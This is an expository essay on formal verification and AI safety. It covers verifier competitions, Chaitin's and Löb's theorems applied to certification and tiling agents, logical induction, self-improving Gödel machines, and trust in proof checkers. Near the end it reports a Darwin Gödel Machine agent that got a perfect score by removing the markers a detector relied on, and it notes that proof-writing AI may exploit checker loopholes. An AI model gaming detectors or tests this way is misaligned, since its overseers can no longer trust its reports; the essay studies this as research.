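The lemma that excludes soundness assumes that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs. Like Gumbau Mezquita's argument about finite checks, the lemma does not account for a verifier that also reads the network's parameters. For example, the calculation at the start of this section covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

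The part of the argument that holds is essentially the result of Katz and colleagues. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no polynomial-time verifier is both sound and complete for all ReLU networks. Agarwal suggests making the problem tractable by restricting inputs to a bounded region, but it is NP-complete there too, as the paper itself notes. Verification can be fast if the verifier doesn't have to be complete, which Agarwal also allows. For example, the rough calculation that gave a limit of 4 is fast and sound, and it covers every permitted input.

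Agarwal's stronger point is that alignment has no agreed formal definition. Without one, a claim that a system is "99% aligned" has no clear meaning, however fast the verifier is.

### What should the proof be about?

The specifications in the competition are precise because they are narrow. A typical specification for an image classifier requires that small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph never alter the label. It does not cover a new photograph of the same object from another angle.

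The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One of them must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers did this for several rewordings of a question and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the results. The specification is that the classifier answers correctly everywhere in the box. But other rewordings may fall outside the box, and parts of it may correspond to no sentence. A proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. Even so, 662 of the 1,080 specifications in this test were false.

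Yao argues that the problem of specification is a logical contradiction: people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but they could make it safe only with examples that cover all those rules. This does not follow, because people can often label examples, such as pictures of cats, without being able to state the rule they are using. It can also be easy to state what a system must never do, even when nobody can state how it should do its job. Few people could write down how to recognise a pedestrian, but "never exceed 30 km/h in this street" is easy to state. A rule such as "do not harm anyone" is still hard to specify.

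Proving a rule about the physical world also requires a model of that world. One test in the competition concerns the stability of a small drone, and the winner solved all 80 cases. The proof represents the drone with a small neural network trained to approximate how a real drone moves in two dimensions. If the approximation is poor, the proof is still valid but the real drone may crash. Another test checks a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. In the test, a separate network generates those images from the aircraft's position, so the guarantee does not cover scenes that network cannot generate, such as one with an unexpected vehicle.

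Several researchers want to extend such guarantees to advanced AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only if it provably meets human requirements. They would have AI extract what a network has learned into ordinary code and write a proof about that code, because they do not expect anyone to verify giant networks directly. People would then need to trust only the proof checker, which can be a short program.

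David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. ARIA, a British government research agency, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its director. One intended use is managing electricity grids.

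Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model most dangerous situations in enough detail for a proof to establish much about them. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require an accurate model of the human body. He also argued that better AI would not soon remove this obstacle, because a model needs measurements as well as reasoning, and that a guarantee about a physical device lasts only as long as somebody keeps inspecting the device.

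These objections are strong against a general proof that an AI system will not hurt people, but weaker against narrow guarantees. For example, a machine that makes DNA could run software that rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, and proving that it always does so requires no model of the body. Electricity grids are also a favourable case, because engineers know the equations well. In one competition test, networks with up to 680,000 parameters predict good settings for a grid, and entrants must determine whether those settings stay close enough to the grid's physical limits as demand varies. The winner solved 68 of 69 cases, though the test's designers concede that the variations in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

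Some evidence supports the hope that AI will do much of the work. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, was built in two months of programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It solved 3,108 cases in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and none of its answers counted as incorrect. This reduces the work of verification, but it does not help anyone decide what to verify.

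For language models, developers therefore still depend mainly on tests. If a system passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. Engineers can combine such figures with proofs about particular components in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use. But these figures apply only to inputs that arise in the same way as the tests, not to inputs that someone deliberately chooses to make the system fail.

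## Does Chaitin's theorem limit the certification of complex AI systems?

By Chaitin's theorem, a theory cannot prove that the Kolmogorov complexity of any specific string exceeds a certain bound. AI systems and the situations they face are often far more complex than that, but a theory may still be able to certify them, because the theorem restricts only proofs that something *is* complex. We can prove many other things about a complex object. The theorem does rule out a certificate for one kind of AI system, an extremely general learner.

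### Certifying a single action

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) asks whether a verifier can certify that an AI system's action complies with a policy. Hasan encodes the system's input, its output and the policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "this output satisfies this policy on this input". The verifier is a sound, effectively axiomatised theory T, which certifies x by proving P(x).

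Hasan's theorem is that, for every large enough n, T proves no sentence of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is Chaitin's and does not depend on the policy. We could replace P(x) with "x = x" and it would still work, because a theory that proves "A and B" also proves B.

The paper then states a corollary that no such verifier can certify every compliant action whose complexity exceeds a given bound. But certifying an action means proving P(x), and the paper drops "K(x) > n" without an argument. Chaitin made a similar mistake when he confused the complexity of a theorem with the complexity it asserts.

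A simple policy is a counterexample to the corollary. Suppose a self-driving car must choose a speed of at most 50. Its input is a sensor record of a million random bits, and it chooses 43. The string x has a complexity of about a million bits, but T can certify the action just by extracting the speed from x and checking that 43 is at most 50. The policy does not require T to prove that x is complex, which T cannot do.

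This example also meets Hasan's one condition on policies, that compliant actions are plentiful. For some constant d and infinitely many m, at least one in 2^d strings of length m must comply. If x uses 8 bits for the speed and 100 bits for the policy, 51 of the 256 possible speeds comply, so d = 103 is enough for a sensor record of any length.

The same reasoning works for every policy that a program can check. If an action x complies, the checking program outputs "yes" on x. The statement that it does so is a true Σ₁ sentence, so even Q proves it. Q therefore certifies every compliant action, however complex. Hasan attributes the supposed limit to a mismatch between the "descriptive capacity" of the theory and the information in the action, but Q has only seven arithmetical axioms and can certify a compliant action with a million random bits.

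Hasan's own examples for vehicles include a minimum stopping distance, which takes only a few arithmetic operations to check. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. The braking figure may be wrong for a wet road, or the sensors may have missed an obstacle, but either problem is just as serious when the sensor record is short.

For some other policies, no program can correctly decide whether each output complies. For example, the output may be a program that the policy forbids from ever opening a valve. Some compliant outputs then have no proof of compliance in T, for the reasons given in the section on Rice's theorem, but complexity does not determine which ones. The program in that section that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is short, yet ZFC cannot prove it safe (if ZFC is consistent). A program with a single "print"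 instruction and a million random bits in a comment is complex, but ZFC easily proves it safe.

Hasan's corollary does hold for some policies about complexity. Suppose an AI system generates 20,000-bit encryption keys, and the policy requires that no program more than ten bits shorter than the key can print it. More than 99.9% of all keys comply, but if T has the 10,100-bit bound from the earlier example, it cannot certify any of them. An engineer would instead check how the system produced the key, for instance whether the bits came from a reliable source of physical noise.

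The paper recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each action, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This helps when compliance takes a long time to work out, because cryptographic methods now let a computer confirm the result of a long calculation from a short certificate. But it does not get around the corollary. Hasan defines T as certifying an action exactly when T contains a proof of P(x), so if the corollary were right about some action, there would be no proof in T to attach.

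### Predictors too powerful to certify

Chaitin's method has a consequence for machine learning, which Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in 2006. In Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a *predictor* is a program that takes any finite string of bits and outputs a guess at the next bit. It *learns* an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes in predicting that sequence. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

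A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually consists only of 0s, even if it begins with a million random bits. But a simple predictor cannot learn *every* sequence up to a high level of complexity:

1. Given a predictor p, write a program that asks p for its first guess and prints the opposite bit. The program then tells p which bit it printed, asks for the next guess, prints the opposite of that, and so on forever.
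2. p is wrong about every bit of this sequence, so it does not learn it.
3. The program consists of p and a fixed number c of extra bits, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c.
4. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then this sequence must have complexity above n. So K(p) is greater than n − c.

Predictors with this power exist, and they need not be much more complex than n. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, and suppose the predictor has h built in. After reading k bits of a sequence, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits each. It picks one whose output matches the k bits and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever can print k + 1 bits, and any two of them that print different sequences differ within the first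 k bits. From then on, the predictor gets every next bit right for every sequence of complexity up to n.

Legg then shows that, for any given theory, there is a level beyond which the theory cannot prove that any predictor has this power. Suppose a program searches the theory's proofs for a sentence of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" and outputs p. The program's length is a constant plus roughly log₂ n bits, so K(p) is at most that. But by step 4, K(p) is greater than n − c. For large n these bounds contradict each other, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that, for a reasonable theory and programming language, the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits.

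(He states the theorem for consistent theories. His proof actually assumes that the sentence the search finds is true, which requires soundness. But consistency is enough if the theory contains PA, because the theory can then go through steps 1 to 4 itself and refute the sentence.)

The unprovable sentence here is only about what the predictor does, but by step 4 it implies that the predictor is complex, so anyone who proved it could also prove a high lower bound on K(p). The sentence "The chosen speed is at most 50" does not imply that the predictor is complex.

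A theory such as PA can still prove that one of a finite list of predictors learns every sequence up to complexity n. The list contains one version of the predictor for each possible value of the number h, which is less than 2^(n+1). For large n, PA cannot prove which version it is. Similarly, PA can prove that most long strings are random but cannot prove this of any particular one.

The power in question is also extreme. Legg describes a short predictor that learns any sequence if some program generates it and reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. After n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. Any program that generates a sequence this predictor fails to learn must therefore take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth bit, for infinitely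 many n. At a billion steps per second, 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years. A similar predictor exists for any faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n).

So a short predictor, whose abilities Legg proves in a few lines, learns every sequence that anyone could keep computing in practice. The predictor itself is hopelessly slow. When the limit on complexity is above a certain level, no theory can certify that a predictor also learns all the other sequences within that limit.

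Legg concludes that his result limits the mathematical analysis of intelligent systems in general. He extends it to agents that learn from rewards, because such an agent must predict which actions will bring rewards. The limit applies to an agent that must succeed in every computable environment up to some high complexity. It does not rule out a proof that an agent succeeds in environments that a computer can feasibly simulate, or that it never takes a forbidden action. Legg suggests restricting the problem and asking how quickly a predictor learns, which matters more in practice than whether it learns eventually.

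### Explaining a complex model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations of AI models. It treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that imitates f. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation counts as simple enough for people to understand if its complexity is at most some number k.

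The central theorem is that if g is simpler than f, the two differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g. Rao derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, which is the smallest amount by which any single output of f could change. This means at least one wrong answer for a model that outputs "approve" or "reject", and an error of at least one cent for a model that outputs prices in whole cents. If the outputs can be any real numbers, the bound is zero.

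This bound does not grow with the difference in complexity. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with an income above 30,000, but reverses its decision for 1,000 randomly chosen 256-bit inputs. Listing the exceptions takes nearly 250,000 bits, so the model is very complex. Yet the one-line income rule is wrong for only 1,000 of about 10^77 possible inputs.

Rao nevertheless argues that the error becomes significant as the gap in complexity increases, and concludes that no regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. If "error" means the worst-case error, this conclusion amounts to little more than the fact that a simpler function is a different function. If it means the average error, the bank's model is an exception, though some other models have no simple explanation that fits them well.

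Rao's example of such a model is a random function f, which answers "yes" or "no" to each of the 2^n possible inputs of n bits by a coin toss. The chance that a given explanation agrees with f on more than three quarters of the inputs is at most e^(−2^n/8), and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits. So if n is large and k is below about 18% of 2^n, it is almost certain that every such explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims that this holds for k up to nearly 2^n, which is false, because an explanation that copies f's answers for 60% of the inputs and answers "yes" to the rest is right about 80% of the time. In any case, a model that does well on new data has captured some pattern in the data, which a random function does not have.

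Rao also suggests that the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands, since it requires that users be able to interpret the output of high-risk systems. But someone who wants to know why a bank rejected them needs an explanation of that decision, not a program that reproduces every decision. Rao points out that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to work for inputs close to a given one.

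None of these theorems concerns what a theory can prove, so none is about incompleteness. The result about random functions comes from counting. Another result, about compression, is that an explanation with a small average error needs roughly as many bits as a compressed copy of f with the same error.

Incompleteness would matter if someone had to prove that a particular model has no simple explanation. Rao wants regulators to assess whether a requirement is mathematically feasible before they impose it. One can show that it is feasible by producing an explanation and measuring its error, but showing that it is infeasible requires a proof that no program of up to k bits imitates f closely enough. That would also prove that K(f) is greater than k, since any program that computes f exactly imitates it perfectly. By Chaitin's argument, a given theory cannot prove this for any k above a certain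 bound. With a bound of around 10,100 bits, a developer could never prove that its model is too complex for a 20,000-bit explanation, even if this were true.

Regulators can avoid this problem by measuring simplicity differently. For example, they could require a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) with at most 20 questions from a fixed list. There are only finitely many such trees, so if the model also has finitely many possible inputs, a program can in principle test every tree on every input and establish that none is accurate enough.

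### Complexity and behaviour

A theory that cannot prove facts about complexity might also be unable to prove facts about behaviour that depend on them. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, investigated this by adding such facts to PA as axioms. For example, one can toss a coin many times to get a long string x, then add the axiom that K(x) is at least the length of x minus 1,000. This axiom is false with probability less than 2^−1000, and if x is long enough, PA alone cannot prove it.

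Such an axiom is almost certain not to help with a sentence chosen in advance, such as "this program never opens the valve". Suppose the sentence followed from the axiom for more than a 2^−1000 share of the possible strings. PA can prove by counting that the axiom is true for at least one of those strings. The sentence follows whichever one it is, so PA could already prove it. (Random axioms may still make some proofs much shorter.)

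However, Bienvenu and colleagues show that if we add *all* true sentences of the form "K(x) > n", the resulting theory proves every true Π₁ sentence, including every true statement that a program never opens the valve. But no program can list these axioms, so nobody could use the theory as a verifier.

Chaitin's argument therefore rules out a certificate only if the certified sentence implies that some specific thing is highly complex. If a very short program could meet the same specification, the sentence has no such implication. For example, a program that always sets a car's speed to 0 never exceeds 50, so a proof that a car's software obeys this limit does not imply that the software is complex. The same is true of every safety property, because a program that does nothing never does the forbidden thing. Rice's theorem and the amount of computation required may still make a safety property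 hard to prove, but Chaitin's theorem adds no further obstacle. By contrast, no short program can learn every sequence up to a high complexity, so a proof that a system has this ability would imply that the system is complex, and Chaitin's argument can rule out such a proof.

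## Can a system prove that its own reasoning, or its successor's, is sound?

A safety certificate is a proof in some theory T, so anyone who relies on it has to assume that what T proves is true. People can make that assumption from outside T. An AI system that does all its reasoning in T would have to prove it inside T, and the same problem arises if the system hands its work to a successor that also uses T. The second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, extends this result from consistency to individual sentences. It shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T already proves P.

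### Löb's theorem

Someone who accepts PA's axioms as true should also accept every sentence of the form

□S → S

where □S again means "S is provable". These are the reflection principles mentioned in the section on truth. PA proves some of them trivially, because if it proves S, it also proves "if S is provable, then S". Löb's theorem states that it proves no others. For any effectively axiomatised theory T that contains PA:

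If T proves □S → S, then T proves S.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it proves the conjecture itself. For a theory T and the sentence 0 = 1, the corresponding statement, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", is equivalent to the consistency of T, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

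Saul Kripke found a short derivation in the other direction, which the MIT lecture notes *Godel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* set out:

1. Suppose T proves □S → S. Let T′ be T with ¬S as an extra axiom.
2. T′ proves ¬S, so it also proves ¬□S, which means that T does not prove S.
3. If T′ were inconsistent, T would prove S, because T could derive a contradiction from ¬S. T′ can carry out this reasoning too. Since it proves that T does not prove S, it proves Con(T′).
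4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent.
5. So T proves S.

Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, which was whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability*. Gödel's sentence, by contrast, is equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA does not prove it. PA does prove H, by Löb's theorem, because it proves □H → H. This is not obvious from the equivalence alone, which would hold whether H were true and provable or false and unprovable. Henkin refereed Löb's paper and noticed that the proof used only □H → H, one half of the equivalence, which led to the general theorem.

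PA also proves a formal version of the theorem, □(□S → S) → □S, for every S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a small logic based on this principle. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that this logic yields everything PA can prove about provability using only □ and words like "not" and "if". Unlike PA, the logic is decidable.

Löb's theorem can even help two programs rely on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied programs that read each other's code before playing. Suppose each program cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other will. Let A and B stand for "the first cooperates" and "the second cooperates", so A is equivalent to □B and B to □A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves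 each of them, so by these equivalences both are true. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

### An agent that wants to build a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) used Löb's theorem to pose a problem about AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. The paper calls an agent *tiling* if the agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

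Suppose that an agent acts only if it finds a proof in T that the act is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Building the successor is itself an act, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe:

1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor performs an act *a* only if □Safe(*a*).
2. It needs to prove that the successor performs *a* only if Safe(*a*).
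3. The obvious way to get there is to prove □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) for every act *a*.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for acts that it also proves safe. If T proved it for all acts, it would prove that every act is safe, including opening the valve from the earlier examples.

The agent could check every act in advance, but the successor is supposed to think of acts the agent has not considered. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

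Rice's theorem implies that some safe programs have no safety proof, but a developer can usually choose another program. The Löbian obstacle is a different problem because it affects the most natural choice of successor, one that follows exactly the same rule as the original agent. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds that delegation is harder than approving a single act, because the agent has to vouch for every judgement its successor might make.

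The obstacle depends on the successor treating a proof in T as permission to act. Suppose the successor sets speeds, and a speed is safe if it is at most 50. If the successor compares each speed with 50 before setting it, T can easily prove that it never exceeds 50. If it instead sets any speed that T *proves* to be at most 50, then to show that it never sets a speed of 60, T would have to prove that T itself never proves "60 is at most 50". That amounts to proving Con(T). So an agent can often avoid the obstacle by building a successor that checks a simple condition directly. The self-modifying program in the reply to Gumbau Mezquita, whose answers stay even, is safe for a similar reason.

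### A ladder of theories, and other ways out

A relaxed rule could count an act as acceptable if it is safe *or* if T proves it acceptable. The agent could then approve its successor, but it could also approve any other act, however dangerous. By definition, an act is acceptable if T proves it acceptable. T can prove this implication for every act, as it can for Henkin's sentence, so by Löb's theorem T proves every act acceptable.

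A sounder method is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T together with the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The line ends with an agent that uses T, which cannot approve a successor that also uses T. There are theories above all the finite levels, but every descent from them is still finite, as with Gentzen's ordinals.

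The later agents can also prove less. If T is PA, T₁ proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which PA cannot prove. This may matter little in practice, because engineering proofs rarely need such strong principles, and anyone who wants a hundred generations can start with T₁₀₀. But the designers have to choose the maximum number of generations in advance.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe two constructions without such a descent. The first is an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, numbered separately from the ladder. Each Tₙ contains PA and the principle:

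If n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can prove the condition for its own n by calculation. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₁, and so on forever, without the theories getting weaker. If T₀ could prove the condition for all n at once, adding one to every index would turn its proofs into proofs in T₁. T₀ could then prove its own consistency, and would therefore be inconsistent. This reasoning can be carried out within T₀, so T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, in other words that ZFC is inconsistent.

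That conclusion is false if ZFC is consistent, and an agent might act on it. For example, a program might open a valve and close it only when a search through ZFC's theorems finds a contradiction. The agent would prove that the valve eventually closes, although it would stay open forever.

The second construction adds a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number, and a principle that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, the statement is true of κ − 1. If a successor proves that an act is safe for the next κ steps, the original agent can conclude that it is safe for the next κ − 1 steps. The theory is consistent because its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. The principle has no effect when κ = 0, and for each larger number it follows from the case before. The designers can therefore make κ as large as they like. But it is hard to say what κ would mean to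 the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as technical demonstrations, not as designs for real agents.

Weaver adds a predicate for "assertible" to PA and uses intuitionistic logic to reason about it. He shows that such a system can verify its own soundness in a certain sense, provided that its arithmetical theorems are true, but assertibility is a weaker notion than truth. For example, the system can refute the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" but cannot prove that the sentence is not assertible. It proves only that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

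### Logical induction

Another response is to ask for well-founded confidence instead of proof. The probabilistic truth predicate described earlier does this, but no program can compute it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language such as PA's and updates these probabilities every day.

The idea is modeled on a stock market. A share in a sentence S pays one dollar if S is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. An algorithm sets the prices, and programs called *traders* buy and sell shares. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

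Suppose, for example, the market sells shares in the sentences "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s and the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling a share in each sentence. So the prices must approach 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. The inductor settles on 10% long before it can calculate the digits.

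The same reasoning implies that the inductor, in a sense, trusts its future beliefs. Roughly, if it conditions now on its probability for S being above 80% on some later day, it gives S a probability of at least about 80%. Otherwise a trader could buy S now, on that condition, for less than 80 cents and sell it later for more. The inductor may violate this rule at first, but the violations shrink towards zero.

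This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the trust is never complete. If PA is consistent, a logical inductor for PA becomes practically certain, as the days n pass, that no proof in PA of even up to 2ⁿ symbols leads to a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for every sentence independent of PA.

The algorithm is far too slow to run. Every day it takes more traders into account and searches through sets of prices for one that they cannot exploit. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no date by which its probabilities become reliable. They also concern beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor must judge what the successor will *do*. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists posts including "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)" and "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Abram Demski,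 who has worked on the problem for years, says he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results look strong enough and the solutions they need look less suspicious.

### Self-improvement by proof and by testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that uses proofs to improve itself. Its axioms describe its hardware, its environment and the rewards it is supposed to collect. Part of the program searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the change now will bring a higher expected reward than continuing to search for a better change.

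Replacing a slow sorting routine in this way need not involve Löb's theorem. The obstacle can return if the new code includes a new proof searcher that will choose later changes. To show that those changes will help, the machine may need to infer "this change helps" from "the searcher has proved that this change helps". Proofs about expected reward in a complicated environment are also extremely hard to find, and nobody has built a practical Gödel machine of the original kind.

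In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing in the system described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the surrounding code that lets it read and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent examine its failures and modify its own code. The language model stays the same.
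3. Test the new agent on programming tasks. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker agents lets the search return to ideas that improve results only after several more changes. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These scores depend on the language models available at the time. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step in which the agent generates several solutions and picks one.

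None of this proves that a change is an improvement. In one of the experiment's case studies, the agents were supposed to stop claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

Several groups have developed the method further. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues question the assumption that agents with better test scores produce better descendants. Their system judges an agent by its whole line of descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Live-SWE-Agent, described in the same survey, changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (February 2026), agents also share experience with each other. The original system had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A later system, Hyperagents, also makes the procedure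 for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) investigates what any automatic test of proposed changes, which it calls a *gate*, can guarantee. In its simplest model, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise scores 0. No gate that always gives an answer can accept exactly the changes that raise the score. The counterexample is a proposed replacement that runs the gate on itself and then makes the verdict wrong, much like Panigrahy and Sharan's uncertifiable program. Letting the gate make random choices does not help if it must still be right at least two thirds of the time in every case.

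A test that requires a proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, never accepts a false improvement if the theory used for the proofs is sound. But Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many true ones. In their model, the old program is the hard one to judge, because confirming its score of 0 may require a proof that it runs forever. If the old program halts and outputs 0, every true improvement can be proved with a record of the new program's run.

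Time limits get rid of the self-referential replacement. If every program must finish within a fixed number of steps, the gate can run all the candidates, and a candidate has no time to run the whole gate. But the gate then measures only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that get better by this measure and worse in reality. With six tasks, it looks like this:

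| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every change, even without any program trying to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a much longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

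They also say that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. This assumes that human judgement is not computable, which Lucas and Penrose argued for but did not establish. The practical case for human review is that people can notice problems that the gate does not measure.

### How people come to trust a proof checker

People who use proof checkers also have to trust something they cannot prove without assuming something else. They keep the trusted part small and examine it in several independent ways. Most of Lean's software only helps users write proofs and translates them into a very simple language. A *kernel* then checks the result. A mistake outside the kernel should not matter, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from.

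A *soundness bug* is a mistake in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported one during the release history of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers kept the kernel but added features to make it faster, such as arithmetic with very large numbers, and introduced some soundness bugs. Ordinary testing is not good at finding them because they tend to occur in cases the developers never thought of.

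Lean4Lean is a second checker for Lean 4, itself written in Lean. It could check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 20% to 50% more time than the original kernel. A bug that affects only one of the two checkers is likely to make them disagree. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in algebra, describes checking its proofs with both Lean4Lean and lean4checker, a tool that reruns everything through the kernel from the beginning.

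This second pass guards against proofs that avoid the kernel. A program can add statements to Lean's list of established results with the kernel's check switched off. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, gives an example where someone adds a "proof" of a contradiction this way. The service's own verification tool accepts it, but lean4checker starts again with an empty list and rejects it. Such loopholes matter more when an AI system writes the proofs, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards exploiting loopholes.

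The Lean4Lean project also aims to prove in Lean that the new checker follows Lean's logical rules, and had partly done so by 2024. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the proof is about whether the code follows the rules, not whether the rules are consistent. Mario Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent after adding any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*, which are extremely large infinite sets. Set theorists generally accept that assumption, but it is stronger than the consistency of ZFC alone.

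In 2006, John Harrison verified a model of HOL Light's small kernel. Using HOL Light itself, he proved its logic consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. He also proved the full logic consistent, using a stronger version of HOL Light with an added axiom. The reasons for accepting that axiom came from outside the system.

As *The Equational Theories Project* notes, no kernel can tell whether the formal statement and its definitions are the intended ones.

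### Does Löb's theorem matter if a system relies on evidence?

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove, but a system can have good evidence for a claim that it cannot prove. Mathematicians have worked in ZFC for decades without finding a contradiction, which is evidence that it is consistent. An AI system could assign its consistency a probability of 99.99% and use ZFC accordingly.

The MIT notes draw the same distinction for people. If someone learned from a brain scan exactly which arithmetical sentences they would ever accept, they still could not consistently accept, by the same strict standards, that all of those sentences are true. They could still believe it based on psychological, rather than mathematical, evidence about their own reliability.

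Chalmers's reply to Penrose showed that a system can become inconsistent if it is certain that its own reasoning is sound. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent if an agent can form self-referential sentences. It offers two logics that avoid this. These results don't apply to a system that is very confident but not certain.

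Critics have doubted from the start that proof-based agents are a good model of AI. One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* objects that almost any form of learning is self-modification, so AI systems already modify themselves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent cannot prove anything about its environment without assuming probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, and that its proofs are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a strong objection to proofs about what will happen in the world, but it does not apply to a proof that a program follows a rule such as the speed limit above.

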